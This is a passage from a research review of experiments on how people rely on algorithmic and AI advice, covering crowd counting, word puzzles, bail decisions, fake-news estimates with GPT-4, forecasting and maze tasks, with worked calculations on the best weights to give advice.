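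Participants' confidence followed a similar pattern. On easy photographs, true advice from the algorithm raised confidence by about 8 percentage points more than doubled advice did. On hard photographs, the difference was about 3 points, and doubled advice raised confidence almost as much as true advice.

The most likely reason is that participants could judge the advice only against what they saw in the photograph. Someone looking at 15 people can see that advice of 30 is wrong, but if they guess 400 for a crowd of 1,000, they have little reason to think that advice of 1,000 is more accurate than advice of 2,000, because both are far above their guess.

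People may also be more willing to accept advice that is higher than their own estimate. In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) asked 216 students to estimate large quantities and then showed them other students' estimates. The students gave more weight to estimates above their own than to those below. When most people undercount a large crowd, both the true number and the doubled one will usually be higher than their first guess, so this tendency would make them more willing to accept either.

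Participants could have checked the advice by counting, since they saw each photograph again before their second answer. At two people per second, counting 15 people takes less than ten seconds, while counting 1,000 takes more than eight minutes. The researchers paid $1.50 for a task they expected to take about ten minutes, so the time needed to count 1,000 people was worth about $1.25. That is more than twice the bonus, which depended on all ten photographs and went to only one participant in five, so declining to count was sensible.

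Participants also showed no sign of taking less care with the algorithm's advice. Bogert and colleagues had predicted that people would spend less time on their second answer when the advice came from an algorithm, but they found no such effect in any of the experiments.

### Whether the doubled advice did harm

Failing to notice a wrong number is not always harmful. Suppose a photograph shows 1,000 people, the advice is 2,000, and a participant gives the advice a weight of 0.45, the average in experiment 3.

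| First guess | Final answer after doubled advice | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,120 | 600 | 120 |
| 900 | 1,395 | 100 | 395 |

The participant who guessed 400 is much better off. The true count would have helped this person less, because a weight of 0.45 on advice of 1,000 gives a final answer of 670, still 330 too low. Doubling the advice offsets both undercounting and the habit of moving only part of the way toward the advice. The participant who guessed 900 was only 100 too low, and the doubled advice nearly quadrupled that error.

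If people give the advice a weight of 0.45, advice that is twice the true number improves any first guess below about 71% of the true number or above 200% of it, and makes guesses in between worse. Whether the advice did harm depends on how far off the first guesses were, which the published tables do not show. They report accuracy only as a ranking, which averages 0.5 on every photograph regardless of how large the errors are.

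The ten students' guesses can be used instead. For the fifteen crowds of 703 to 4,609 people, giving doubled advice a weight of 0.45 would have improved 126 of the 150 guesses, and in 84 of the 150 cases it would have brought the student closer to the truth than correct advice with the same weight. For the ten crowds of 65 to 443 people, it would have improved only 50 of the 100 guesses. Doubled advice would therefore have done the most harm on small crowds, where the online participants were also better at resisting it.

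The weight of 0.45 is an average over all the photographs and both labels. The coefficients imply that participants gave doubled advice from the algorithm a weight of roughly 0.6 on hard photographs. At that weight, doubled advice improves a first guess that is too low only if the guess is less than 57% of the true number. It would still have improved 108 of the students' 150 guesses about the larger crowds.

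Other evidence on first guesses is mixed. Jayles and colleagues found that the logarithm of the typical estimate was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value. For a true value of 1,000, that gives an estimate of about 500, which doubled advice would improve. But in the estimation task in *Social information use in adolescents*, first estimates were only about 10% too low on average, and the figure was similar for adults on Mechanical Turk. With errors that small, doubled advice would usually make estimates worse.

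A gain over the first guess also does not show that participants gave the advice the right weight. Suppose that someone cannot tell true advice from doubled advice and is equally likely to see either. Let f be the first guess as a fraction of the true number. The single weight that minimises the average squared error is

w = (1 − f)(1.5 − f) / {½[(1 − f)² + (2 − f)²]}

If a participant guesses 400 for a photograph of 1,000 people, f is 0.4 and the best weight on the advice is 0.45. If the guess is 900, the best weight is only 0.10. The best weight increases with the size of the undercount, even though half of the advice is wrong. Giving more weight to advice on hard photographs was therefore reasonable if participants undercounted more on them, as the students did.

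When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, however, participants probably relied on it somewhat too much on average, at least if they undercounted. Participants gave the advice a weight of roughly 0.6 on hard photographs. For someone who undercounts, the best weight is below 0.6 however low the first guess is, and it is 0.40 for a first guess of half the true number. Many of those who undercounted still did better than if they had ignored the advice.

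Participants could not have known how far they had undercounted or that half of the advice was double the true number. Following the advice on hard photographs would have helped many of them because their own guesses were too low and the wrong advice was too high. If the wrong advice had been half the true number instead, someone who guessed 600 for a crowd of 1,000 would have moved down to 555. Deferring whenever a photograph looks hard works well when the wrong advice is too high and badly when it is too low, and experiment 3 tested only the first case.

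### Limits of the experiments

All participants were online workers in the United States. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that these workers may be more comfortable with technology than the general public. That could have inflated the label's effect, although it is less clear why it would inflate the rise with difficulty. The bonus was also small, so participants lost little money by answering carelessly.

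The lack of feedback matters more for interpreting the results. Outside an experiment, people who use the same program repeatedly often find out when it was wrong. A participant who learned the true counts would soon have discovered that the advice was perfect in experiments 1 and 2, or sometimes far too high in experiment 3. The results show how people use advice on hard tasks when they have only a label and their own impression to go on, but not whether they would keep deferring to an algorithm after seeing it fail on large crowds.

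The doubled advice was 100% too high on easy and hard photographs alike, and it appeared on half of the photographs overall, so it did not reproduce shared difficulty either. A real program might count small crowds almost perfectly and make most of its mistakes on dense ones. Participants would then need to be more suspicious of its advice on hard photographs, but in experiment 3 they stopped distinguishing good advice from bad on those photographs.

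People also expect computers to count well, as Schecter pointed out in the University of Georgia's press release. Bogert and colleagues expect the shift towards algorithms to be universal for difficult questions with correct answers, but they tested only one such task. They also note that earlier experiments on other tasks found either that difficulty had no effect on algorithm appreciation or that people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder.

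## Word association, creative writing, bail and fake news

Members of the group that ran the crowd-counting experiments also compared algorithmic and human advice on word puzzles, picture captions and bail decisions. Two economists in Osaka made the same comparison for fake news. None of these experiments shows that harder questions increase reliance on algorithms more than reliance on people. Harder questions slightly increased the use of both kinds of advice for captions, but not for bail or fake news.

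### Word puzzles

Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, gave 154 online workers 18 puzzles each. Each puzzle showed three words, and the solver had to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "base", "room" and "bowling", the answer is "ball". The puzzles were medium, hard or very hard, depending on how long earlier solvers had taken.

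After giving a first answer, participants received advice that they believed came either from an algorithm trained on similar puzzles or from the consensus of other people. For six puzzles, the advice was a suggested answer. For another six, it was a probability that the participant's own answer was right, and for the last six, participants could pay ten cents to see a suggestion. Half of the advice was good and half was bad. A good suggestion was the correct answer, while a bad one fitted only two of the three words. For "cross", "rain" and "tie", the correct answer is "bow", and the bad suggestion was "hair", which doesn't go with "rain".

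Across 2,772 responses, participants changed their first answer 31% of the time when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 18% of the time when it was labelled as coming from other people. The difference was statistically significant at all three levels of difficulty, and for both good and bad advice. But Bogert and colleagues treated difficulty as a control variable, and they report no test of whether people changed more answers on harder puzzles or whether the difference between the labels grew with difficulty. They also compare the labels separately by difficulty and by advice quality, so it is unclear whether people followed bad advice more often on hard puzzles.

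The 31% and 18% figures exaggerate the effect of the label because one group was better at the puzzles than the other. The paper's counts and percentages imply the following results.

| | Algorithm label | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,548 | 1,224 |
| First answer right | 59% | 73% |
| Wrong first answers that participants changed | 68% | 60% |
| Right first answers that participants changed | 6% | 3% |
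| Wrong first answers that participants corrected | 27% | 33% |
| Final answer right | 67% | 80% |

Participants in the algorithm group made more mistakes at first, so they had more answers that needed changing. Chance may have put weaker solvers in that group, or people who expected an algorithm's help may have tried less hard on their first answer. If only wrong first answers count, the difference between the groups falls from about 13 percentage points to about 7.5. The algorithm label still seems to matter, because it nearly doubled the odds of a change when Bogert and colleagues controlled for whether the first answer was right, among other things.

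This imbalance also changes the meaning of the paper's other main result, that people with algorithmic advice were less likely to end up with the correct answer. The gap in accuracy was already there before the advice. Accuracy then rose by nearly 8 points in the algorithm group and nearly 7 points in the other group, although *Did my computer say it best?*, the university's article about the study from the Terry College of Business, reports that people who relied on algorithms "didn't improve their performance". The algorithm group corrected a smaller share of its mistakes, but weaker solvers might have done so however the advice was labeled.

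Most of the unhelpful changes did not reduce accuracy. Across both groups, participants replaced 351 wrong answers with other wrong answers, and replaced only 78 of about 1,800 right answers with wrong ones. The advice may have done more harm to their sense of how well they were doing. Participants were about as confident after bad advice from the algorithm as they were after good advice from other people.

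### Captions

Bogert's dissertation also describes an experiment in which 419 people wrote captions for ten pictures. The easy pictures were landscapes that needed an accurate description, and the hard ones were cartoons from *The New Yorker* that needed a joke. Participants then saw a recommended caption, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a crowd of 5,000 people. They could keep their own caption, write a new one, adapt the recommended one or use it unchanged. The best captions earned a bonus.

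Participants used advice slightly more for the cartoons than for the landscapes. Bogert's simplest model implies that, when the advice was labelled as coming from a crowd, a typical participant kept their own caption for 73% of landscapes and 68% of cartoons, and used the recommendation unchanged for 20% of landscapes and 23% of cartoons.

The algorithm label had no significant effect. The estimated extra effect on cartoons was −0.002 on the model's log-odds scale, compared with 0.22 for difficulty itself. Bogert concludes that the type of task explains the contrast with crowd counting, but the estimate is too imprecise to support that, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.27. In crowd counting, the extra effect was a quarter as large as that of difficulty. The same ratio here would give an extra effect of about 0.06, which is too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

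The small general rise is also weak evidence that people defer when a task feels hard, because the advice was probably much better for the cartoons than for the landscapes. Bogert wrote the recommended landscape captions, while each recommended cartoon caption had beaten thousands of others to win the magazine's caption contest. Someone who had written a weak joke and then read the winning one had a good reason to switch. It is surprising that people did not use such good advice more.

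### Bail

In the bail experiment, 353 people decided how much a defendant should have to pay to stay out of jail before trial. Bogert adapted the cases from real hearings in an American city. The advice was an amount labeled either as coming from an algorithm trained on 5,000 similar cases or as the average of 5,000 people's answers.

Bogert struggled to make some bail cases harder than others. In pilot tests, Bogert tried several approaches, such as giving participants more information about the defendant or an example of a normal bail amount, but most made little difference. Three judges told Bogert that all bail decisions were about equally difficult. In the final version, participants read that a judge had found the case easy or hard, but Bogert had assigned these descriptions at random.

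Participants spent about 31% longer on cases they believed a judge had found hard, and they were less confident about them. But they did not give the advice more weight. The average weight on the crowd's advice was 0.475 for "easy" cases and about 0.03 lower for "hard" ones. At both levels of difficulty, the weight was about 0.03 higher when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. None of these differences in weight was statistically significant.

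The lack of a general difficulty effect is informative because the 95% interval for the change in weight, about −0.08 to 0.02, rules out a rise as large as the one in the crowd-counting experiments. The result for the algorithm label is less informative because the interval for its extra effect on "hard" cases, about −0.08 to 0.07, includes the 0.037 from crowd counting.

Participants had little reason to rely more on advice for the "hard" cases. The label did not make them worse at judging a case, and a case that was hard for a judge might well be hard for an algorithm or a crowd too. The experiment therefore shows that labelling a case "hard" is not enough to make people defer to advice, but it does not test whether they defer more when a case really is harder. Bogert also told participants to "incorporate the advice", which may have raised the weight they gave it in every condition.

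Bogert then combined the data on captions and bail with data from the first crowd-counting experiment, for a total of 10,527 responses. The algorithm label raised the weight on advice by about 0.11 more for counting than for captions. Across the three tasks, the label's extra effect on hard items was about 0.02 and not statistically significant. The evidence that difficulty increases reliance on algorithms in particular therefore comes from crowd counting alone.

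### Fake news

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024, revised February 2026) used a real AI system as the adviser. They asked 220 students at the University of Osaka to read 30 short news articles and estimate what percentage of each a person had written. People had written ten of the articles, a language model had written ten, and the other ten began with human text and ended with machine text. Students earned more if their estimates were accurate.

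All the machine-written text came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, so the experiment cannot show whether reliance depends on which model wrote the article. Fu and Hanaki note that text from newer models may be harder to detect, which may change how people rely on advice.

Each student made an estimate, then saw one from GPT-4, another student or a linguistics expert. Fu and Hanaki scored accuracy from 0 to 1. A score of 0.72 means the estimates were off by 28 percentage points on average. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.60.

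| Adviser | Average accuracy of advice | Average weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, sessions in 2023 and 2024 | 0.721 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4, sessions in 2025 | 0.722 | 0.505 |
| Students in the same session | 0.719 | 0.326 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 0.716 | 0.322 |
| Linguistics experts | 0.692 | 0.551 |

In the main experiment, students gave GPT-4 nearly twice as much weight as they gave other students, although its average accuracy was almost the same. They also weighted the experts heavily, though the experts' estimates were the least accurate. Fu and Hanaki do not consider the accuracy comparison with experts fair, because they paid the students for accuracy but not the experts. The students' own first estimates scored about 0.70, close to the accuracy of the advice. When a student's estimate and the advice are equally accurate, the benchmark weight for the advice is 0.5.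 By that benchmark, it is clearer that students gave other students too little weight than that they gave GPT-4 too much.

Fu and Hanaki predicted that students would rely more on advice about the mixed articles, because a proportion seems harder to judge than an all-or-nothing case. They found no such effect. In the full sample, the weight on advice for the mixed articles was within 0.01 of the weight for articles written entirely by a person or entirely by GPT-2.

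But students' first estimates were 3 to 4 points more accurate on the mixed articles than on the others, so by this measure the mixed articles were not harder. This is partly due to the scoring. Someone who is unsure and answers 50% will be nearly right about an article that is half human-written, but will be off by 50 points if a person wrote all of it.

Article topic provides a better test. Students' first estimates were about 1.5 points less accurate for politics, business and science than for culture, sport and other lighter topics. The weight on advice was only 0.015 higher for the harder topics, which was not a significant difference. However, the difference in difficulty was also small, because an extra 1.5 points on an average error of about 30 is an increase of only 5%. If the adviser's accuracy stayed the same, the best weight would rise only from 0.50 to about 0.52, which is too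 small a change for the experiment to detect reliably.

Students might have had a better reason to rely on GPT-4 for the harder topics, because its advice helped more there. In the 2023 and 2024 sessions, the advice improved their accuracy by about 5.5 points on harder topics and 0.5 points on easier ones. In 2025, the improvements were about 6 points and zero. The topics that were harder for students were apparently not harder for GPT-4, so shared difficulty was low. But students gave the advice about the same weight on both kinds of topic. They did not see their results until the end, so they could not learn from them where GPT-4 was most useful.

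### Finding an answer and recognising one

Bogert's dissertation cites an old distinction between problems that produce a "eureka" moment when someone explains the answer and problems whose correct answer is hard to demonstrate.

Word puzzles produce the eureka moment, as anagrams do. Given "cross", "rain" and "tie", anyone who sees "bow" can confirm that it makes "crossbow", "rainbow" and "bow tie". A harder puzzle therefore makes people more likely to fail on their own without making a suggestion much harder to check. Sensible solvers will accept more suggestions on hard puzzles because they more often lack an answer of their own. This carries little risk if they check each suggestion against all three words, since a wrong answer like "hair" fits "cross" and "tie" but not "rain".

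The results suggest that people usually recognised a correct answer when they saw one. Even if every participant had paid for the optional suggestions, they would have seen the correct answer on only a third of the puzzles, yet they corrected 27% of their wrong first answers in one group and 33% in the other. Some of these corrections probably came from participants rethinking the puzzle, especially when the advice gave a low probability that their first answer was right. Participants rarely changed a correct answer, which suggests that they could tell when their own answer fitted.

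Checking can still fail. Someone who has never heard of a crossbow cannot confirm that "bow" is right, and harder puzzles may use less familiar phrases. A solver in a hurry might also accept "hair" after checking only two of the words.

Students had no such check for the news articles. A student who saw an estimate of 70% could reread the article, but nothing in it would confirm that figure. Fu and Hanaki's results imply that students gave exactly correct advice only about 0.06 more weight than advice that was 50 points off. They could hardly tell good advice from bad, so they had to rely on their opinion of the adviser. This may be why they gave GPT-4 and the experts so much more weight than they gave other students.

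Captions fall in between, because people know at once whether they find a joke funny but cannot be sure the judges will agree. Bail decisions and ratings of how trustworthy a face looks have no correct answer to recognise.

People could accept more advice on hard word puzzles without deferring blindly. A better test of blind deference would be how often they give up a right answer after seeing a bad suggestion. This should be about equally rare on medium and very hard puzzles if people check suggestions, but more common on the very hard ones if they defer because a puzzle feels hard.

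## Forecasting, where harder questions did not raise reliance

Forecasting next month's exchange rate is hard in a different way from counting a crowd in a photograph. The crowd has a definite size, and a good enough program can count it. Nobody can know the exchange rate yet, so even the best possible forecaster or algorithm will often be wrong.

Bogert and colleagues contrast their crowd-counting results with two earlier papers. They read one as finding that difficulty had no effect on algorithm appreciation, and the other as finding that people relied less on algorithms for harder tasks. Both readings have some support, but the first paper barely tested difficulty and the second found only a slight fall in reliance. A third paper, in which outcomes were partly random, provides stronger evidence that people turn away from algorithms on harder tasks.

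### One photograph and a difficulty rating

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) named that effect in *Algorithm appreciation*. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some participants read that the advice was the average guess of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to earlier participants.

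At the end, participants rated how hard it had been to judge the man's weight. These ratings did not correlate with the weight on advice under either label (p > 0.37), the result that Bogert and colleagues cite. But everyone saw the same photograph, so Logg and colleagues compared people who found the same task easier or harder and did not make the task itself harder. Participants also gave the rating after seeing the advice, which may have changed how difficult the task seemed.

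The result is also imprecise. With about 100 people per label, a p-value above 0.37 means a correlation no stronger than about 0.09, and the 95% interval around a correlation of that size runs from −0.11 to 0.28. The correlation of 0.16 that Phillips and colleagues found when people judged the ages of faces is well within that interval. Separate correlations for each label also don't directly test whether difficulty changes the gap between the labels.

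Logg and colleagues then tested two kinds of prediction. In one experiment, 215 people predicted the positions of ten songs in the next *Billboard* chart after seeing each song's earlier positions. In another, 286 people read a description of a fictional man or woman and predicted how that person would rate a potential date.

| Task | Weight on other people's advice | Weight on algorithm's advice | Difference |
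|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Predicting song positions | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Predicting attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Predicting romantic attraction is presumably harder than guessing a man's weight, yet the label made about the same difference in both tasks. Specialists did not expect the result for attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict it, and the researchers expected people's advice to get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. But comparing the tasks provides little evidence about the effect of difficulty, because they differ in many other ways. The song forecasters, for example, had a graph of earlier positions, which probably made their first answers fairly good.

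The last main experiment compared 301 online workers with 70 national security professionals, mostly employees or contractors of the US government. Both groups guessed the man's weight and forecast Tesla's deliveries for 2016, sanctions in response to a cyberattack, and when Britain would begin the process of leaving the EU. The professionals relied less on advice than the online workers did, whether it came from people or an algorithm. They were also less accurate than the online workers after receiving the algorithm's advice. The professionals may have relied on themselves because the questions seemed easier to them, though their forecasts give no sign that the questions were in fact easier for them.

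### Volunteers with a machine forecast

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, studied a forecasting tournament that ran for about seven months. Unpaid volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as what the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar would be on 29 June 2018. Everyone saw a chart of past values. A randomly chosen group also saw a machine forecast on the chart, with a shaded band for its margin of error. The forecast came from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series forward from its past values.

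Nobody gave a first answer before seeing the machine forecast, so this was not a judge-advisor experiment. Abeliuk and colleagues used the group without the machine forecast to estimate what the other group would have believed without it. Suppose the machine gives an outcome an 80% chance, forecasters without the machine give it 40% on average, and forecasters with it give 46%. The second group has moved 6 of the possible 40 points, so its weight on the machine's forecast is 0.15. The full method also uses how closely the forecasts cluster, since people who all move towards one number end up closer to each other.

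The average weight on the machine was only 0.14. Abeliuk and colleagues then related 526 estimates of this weight to features of the questions. They measured difficulty by how inaccurate the group was without the machine. An increase of one standard deviation in difficulty lowered the weight by 0.021 in one version of the analysis, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and by 0.023 in another, which just reached it.

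Bogert and colleagues are therefore right that reliance fell, but the weight on advice would drop only from about 0.14 to 0.12 on a question one standard deviation harder than average. The paper also contradicts itself, since its results section reports less trust in the machine on difficult questions, while its discussion states that forecasters took the machine's advice "when the task is difficult".

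Another of its measures, uncertainty, points the other way. Abeliuk and colleagues called a question uncertain when forecasters without the machine disagreed widely about it. They had expected uncertainty to reduce the machine's influence, but the estimates suggest a slight increase of between 0.011 and 0.018 per standard deviation. Neither figure was statistically significant at the usual threshold. People may well notice this uncertainty while forecasting, whereas the measure of difficulty depends partly on what happened later.

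For one of Logg and colleagues' questions, the advice gave a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016. One did so on 29 December. The advice scored 1.55 on an error scale from 0 to 2, where an answer of 50% would have scored 0.5. By Abeliuk and colleagues' method, a question like this would count as very difficult, although it may have seemed easy to forecasters in November. Such surprises cannot affect how much people rely on a machine beforehand, so they probably obscure any real effect of difficulty.

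Forecasters responded more clearly to how helpful the machine was than to how difficult the question was. Abeliuk and colleagues measured helpfulness as the share of unaided forecasters the machine outperformed. An increase of one standard deviation in helpfulness raised the weight forecasters gave the machine's forecast by about 0.03 overall, by 0.046 among the more skilled half, and by a statistically insignificant 0.015 among the rest. The analysis accounted for helpfulness, so the small fall in weight on difficult questions was probably not just a response to the machine performing worse relative to people on those questions.

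The fall in reliance did little harm, since accuracy hardly changed when Abeliuk and colleagues simulated forecasts with stronger and weaker responses to difficulty. They also found that trusting the machine more on all questions would have been risky, because bad machine forecasts reduced accuracy more than good ones improved it. The machine was about as accurate as the volunteers, whereas the advice in Logg and colleagues' first experiment was near-perfect.

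### When the outcome is partly random

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) tested unpredictability more directly, in nine studies with 4,820 participants. Participants chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's on tasks whose outcomes were more or less predictable. At one extreme, an equation determined the outcome, and at the other, the outcome was random, as the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* explains.

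According to *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. More randomness made a perfect forecast less likely for any forecaster. Yet participants became more likely to choose their own predictions as outcomes grew less predictable, even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average. They gave more weight to their belief that their own predictions had a better chance of being perfect.

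Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error, where each further unit of error matters less to people than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 seems larger than that between missing by 10 and missing by 12. Someone who feels this way will accept a few more large errors for a better chance of being almost exactly right.

Suppose a shop manager can forecast weekly sales with one of two methods. The steady method misses by 9 units every week. The erratic method is exactly right in four weeks out of ten and misses by 16 units in the other six. Suppose also that the manager has diminishing sensitivity to error, with displeasure equal to the square root of the error, so a miss of 16 feels only four times as bad as a miss of 1.

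| | Steady method | Erratic method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 9 | 9.6 |
| Average squared error | 81 | 153.6 |
| Average displeasure | 3 | 2.4 |

The steady method is more accurate on average, and much more so if large errors are especially costly, but the manager prefers the erratic one. This preference depends on the steady method having no chance of a perfect forecast. If sales were fully predictable and the steady method never missed, the manager would feel no displeasure with it, and no erratic method could do better.

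Dietvorst and Bharti also tested this preference without asking people to choose between themselves and a machine. Participants paid more to upgrade to a forecasting model with better odds of perfection than to other models with the same average performance. Expected earnings were also the same, so they cannot easily explain the choice. When two models were equally accurate on average, participants preferred the one whose accuracy varied more. Dietvorst told the school that human forecasters are attractive for the same reason, as people are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything".

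*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) extended the idea to how people make forecasts. In one example, a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with higher numbers more common. The most likely number is 5, but a statistical model that minimises squared error will forecast the average, 3.2, which can never be exactly right. Across 16 studies, people tended to predict the most likely outcome and to prefer models built to do the same.

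Rejecting a forecast of 3.2 is not necessarily a mistake, because the person's goal differs from the one the model was built for. In a contest with a single prize for the closest guess, being right occasionally can be better than being nearly right every time. Dietvorst suggests that people may learn this preference from such contests and apply it to decisions where large errors are expensive. For example, a shop manager with this preference will sometimes order far too much stock.

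*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* (2021) provides some evidence against diminishing sensitivity. This representative survey, which covered credit scoring and the prediction of reoffending, found no sign of it in how many errors people would accept from an algorithm, and no link between accepting such errors and a person's appetite for risk. However, the survey concerned the number of wrong classifications. A borrower either repays or does not, so a prediction cannot be nearly right, and the result does not directly contradict findings about how far a numerical forecast misses.

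A related explanation is that people judge an algorithm against a target when they should compare it with their own performance. In a study described in another Chicago Booth article, participants who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. This comparison would also reduce reliance in unpredictable domains. If a manager wants forecasts within 5 units and random swings in demand are much larger than that, every method will usually miss. The manager then rejects the algorithm for missing the target and relies on personal judgement, which misses more often.

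### Has the algorithm lost its advantage?

People might have a good reason to turn away from an algorithm in an unpredictable domain, because it helps them less there. Suppose that weekly sales consist of a part that an ideal forecaster could predict and a random part that nobody could. The algorithm gets the predictable part exactly right, while the manager's errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 10 units. If the manager's errors and the random part both follow a bell curve, the results are as follows.

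| | Random part of about 1 unit | Random part of about 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's average error | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Manager's average error | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| Algorithm within 1 unit | 68% of weeks | 8% of weeks |
| Manager within 1 unit | 8% of weeks | 6% of weeks |

The algorithm's advantage in average error falls from 7.2 units to 3.3. If the manager had to pay for its forecasts, or enjoyed making forecasts, giving it up could be reasonable when the advantage is 3.3 units but foolish when it is 7.2. But if the algorithm is free and the manager only wants accuracy, the algorithm is still the better choice.

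The algorithm is also still more likely than the manager to be almost exactly right. Wanting a near-perfect forecast therefore justifies the manager's choice in this example only if the manager also believes, wrongly, that personal judgement is more likely to produce one. With predictable sales, that belief would be absurd, since the manager comes within 1 unit in 8% of weeks and the algorithm in 68%. With unpredictable sales, the figures are 6% and 8%, and the manager would need hundreds of weeks of results to notice the difference, so a little overconfidence is enough to change the choice.

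The same reasoning applies to how far someone should move towards an algorithm's forecast. In the example, the best weight on the algorithm is exactly 1 for both predictable and unpredictable sales. A sudden rise in demand makes the manager's and the algorithm's forecasts too low by the same amount, so the random part cancels out and the two differ only by the manager's misjudgement. Someone who treated the two errors as unrelated would calculate a best weight of 0.99 for predictable sales and 0.67 for unpredictable ones. So relying less on the algorithm can result from a reasonable calculation with one wrong assumption.

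Few real algorithms capture everything that is predictable. If a manager knows that a competitor is about to close, for example, the best weight on the algorithm's forecast may be below 1. Abeliuk and colleagues' volunteers could read the news, while the machine had only past values of the series, so it is hard to call their low weight on its forecasts a mistake. Dietvorst and Bharti's participants, by contrast, faced an algorithm that used the best possible strategy, and they knew that it was better on average. They were wrong to reject it if the goal was average accuracy, although some of them may have cared more about being exactly right.

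### Seeing the forecast fail

Unpredictable outcomes also give people more chances to see an algorithm fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to use human forecasters instead of better algorithms. According to Logg and colleagues, participants in that research were less willing to choose an algorithm after seeing its errors, but were more forgiving of their own errors or another participant's. Participants who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent.

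Logg and colleagues repeated the version without results, using one of the earlier study's tasks. They asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus for ranking a US state by its number of airline passengers. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66% when it was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be attachment to one's own judgement, and Dietvorst and Bharti's choice between oneself and an algorithm does not separate the two. A person who rejects an algorithm in that choice might still prefer it to someone else's advice.

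The volunteers in the forecasting tournament did see results, and they gave the machine less weight after it did poorly on earlier questions. This is sensible if a poor record shows that the machine forecasts badly, but when outcomes are largely random, even a good algorithm will have a poor record. In the sales example, the algorithm's average error of 8 units looks bad on its own, but it is smaller than the manager's average error of 11.3 over the same weeks.

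Feedback may partly explain why forecasting and crowd counting gave different results. The people who counted crowds never learned the true numbers, so errors on the hard photographs could not reduce their trust in the algorithm. They could also reasonably imagine that a computer would be able to count 5,000 faces, whereas few people imagine that one can accurately predict next month's exchange rate.

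Language models can now give forecasts along with arguments for them. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, gave human forecasters one of two such assistants and found that the assistants improved accuracy. One was designed to give high-quality advice in the style of the best human forecasters, while the other was overconfident and neglected base rates (how often similar events happen). Better accuracy does not show how much weight people gave the advice, or whether they gave it more weight on harder questions. But an overconfident assistant is a useful test of Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation. On an unpredictable question, a careful assistant might give a probability of 60%, which can never be nearly perfect. An assistant that gives 95% will sometimes be almost exactly right and sometimes badly wrong, so people with diminishing sensitivity to error should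 find it more attractive.

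## Solving mazes with an AI that is right four times in five

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to test whether people accept an AI's wrong answers because checking takes more effort than it is worth. Unlike a prediction about next month, a path through a maze can be checked the same day by anyone with enough time, because it either reaches the exit or runs into a wall. The five studies, with 731 participants in all, are the most direct test of this explanation.

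People accepted more of the AI's wrong answers in bigger mazes, and fewer when the researchers made checking easier or paid more for a right answer. Someone who sensibly weighed effort against reward would respond the same way, but the studies cannot show whether people checked the right amount.

### The mazes and the simulated AI

Participants had to find which of four exits the starting point led to. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Six crowd workers first tried the mazes without help. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard one only if at least one of them failed.

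Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote the AI's suggestions themselves instead of using a real program. They made 80% of the suggestions right because people in pilot studies had solved 83.5% of the mazes alone. They spread the wrong suggestions evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. The AI was therefore as accurate on big mazes as on small ones, although big mazes were harder to solve and their suggestions took longer to check.

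Participants saw the AI's suggestion together with the maze and did not give an answer of their own first, so this was not a judge-advisor experiment. The researchers measured overreliance, and someone who picked exits at random would score 25% on that measure.

Participants first practised alone, then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. The AI made a mistake in one practice maze out of five, so attentive participants could roughly estimate its accuracy. They received no feedback in the main part, and the researchers never told them how accurate the AI was. Participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes, with no bonus in the first three studies.

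### Bigger mazes and highlighted paths

In the first study, 170 people each solved 30 easy and medium mazes, and another 170 each solved 15 hard ones. Half of each group saw only the AI's suggested exit, while the other half also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path always went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

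The second study added 170 people who read the path as a list of steps beside the maze ("left, up, right, up") and compared them with those who had seen it highlighted. In the fourth study, 114 new participants worked on hard mazes and earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues do not name the scale of their estimates, but judging by the size of some, they must be log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a person accepts a wrong suggestion. The last column below converts each estimate into the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that a person would accept after that change, if they otherwise accepted half.

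| Change | Fall in log-odds | 95% interval | From 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze instead of medium, no path | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 | 2% |
| Highlighted path, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 | 46% |
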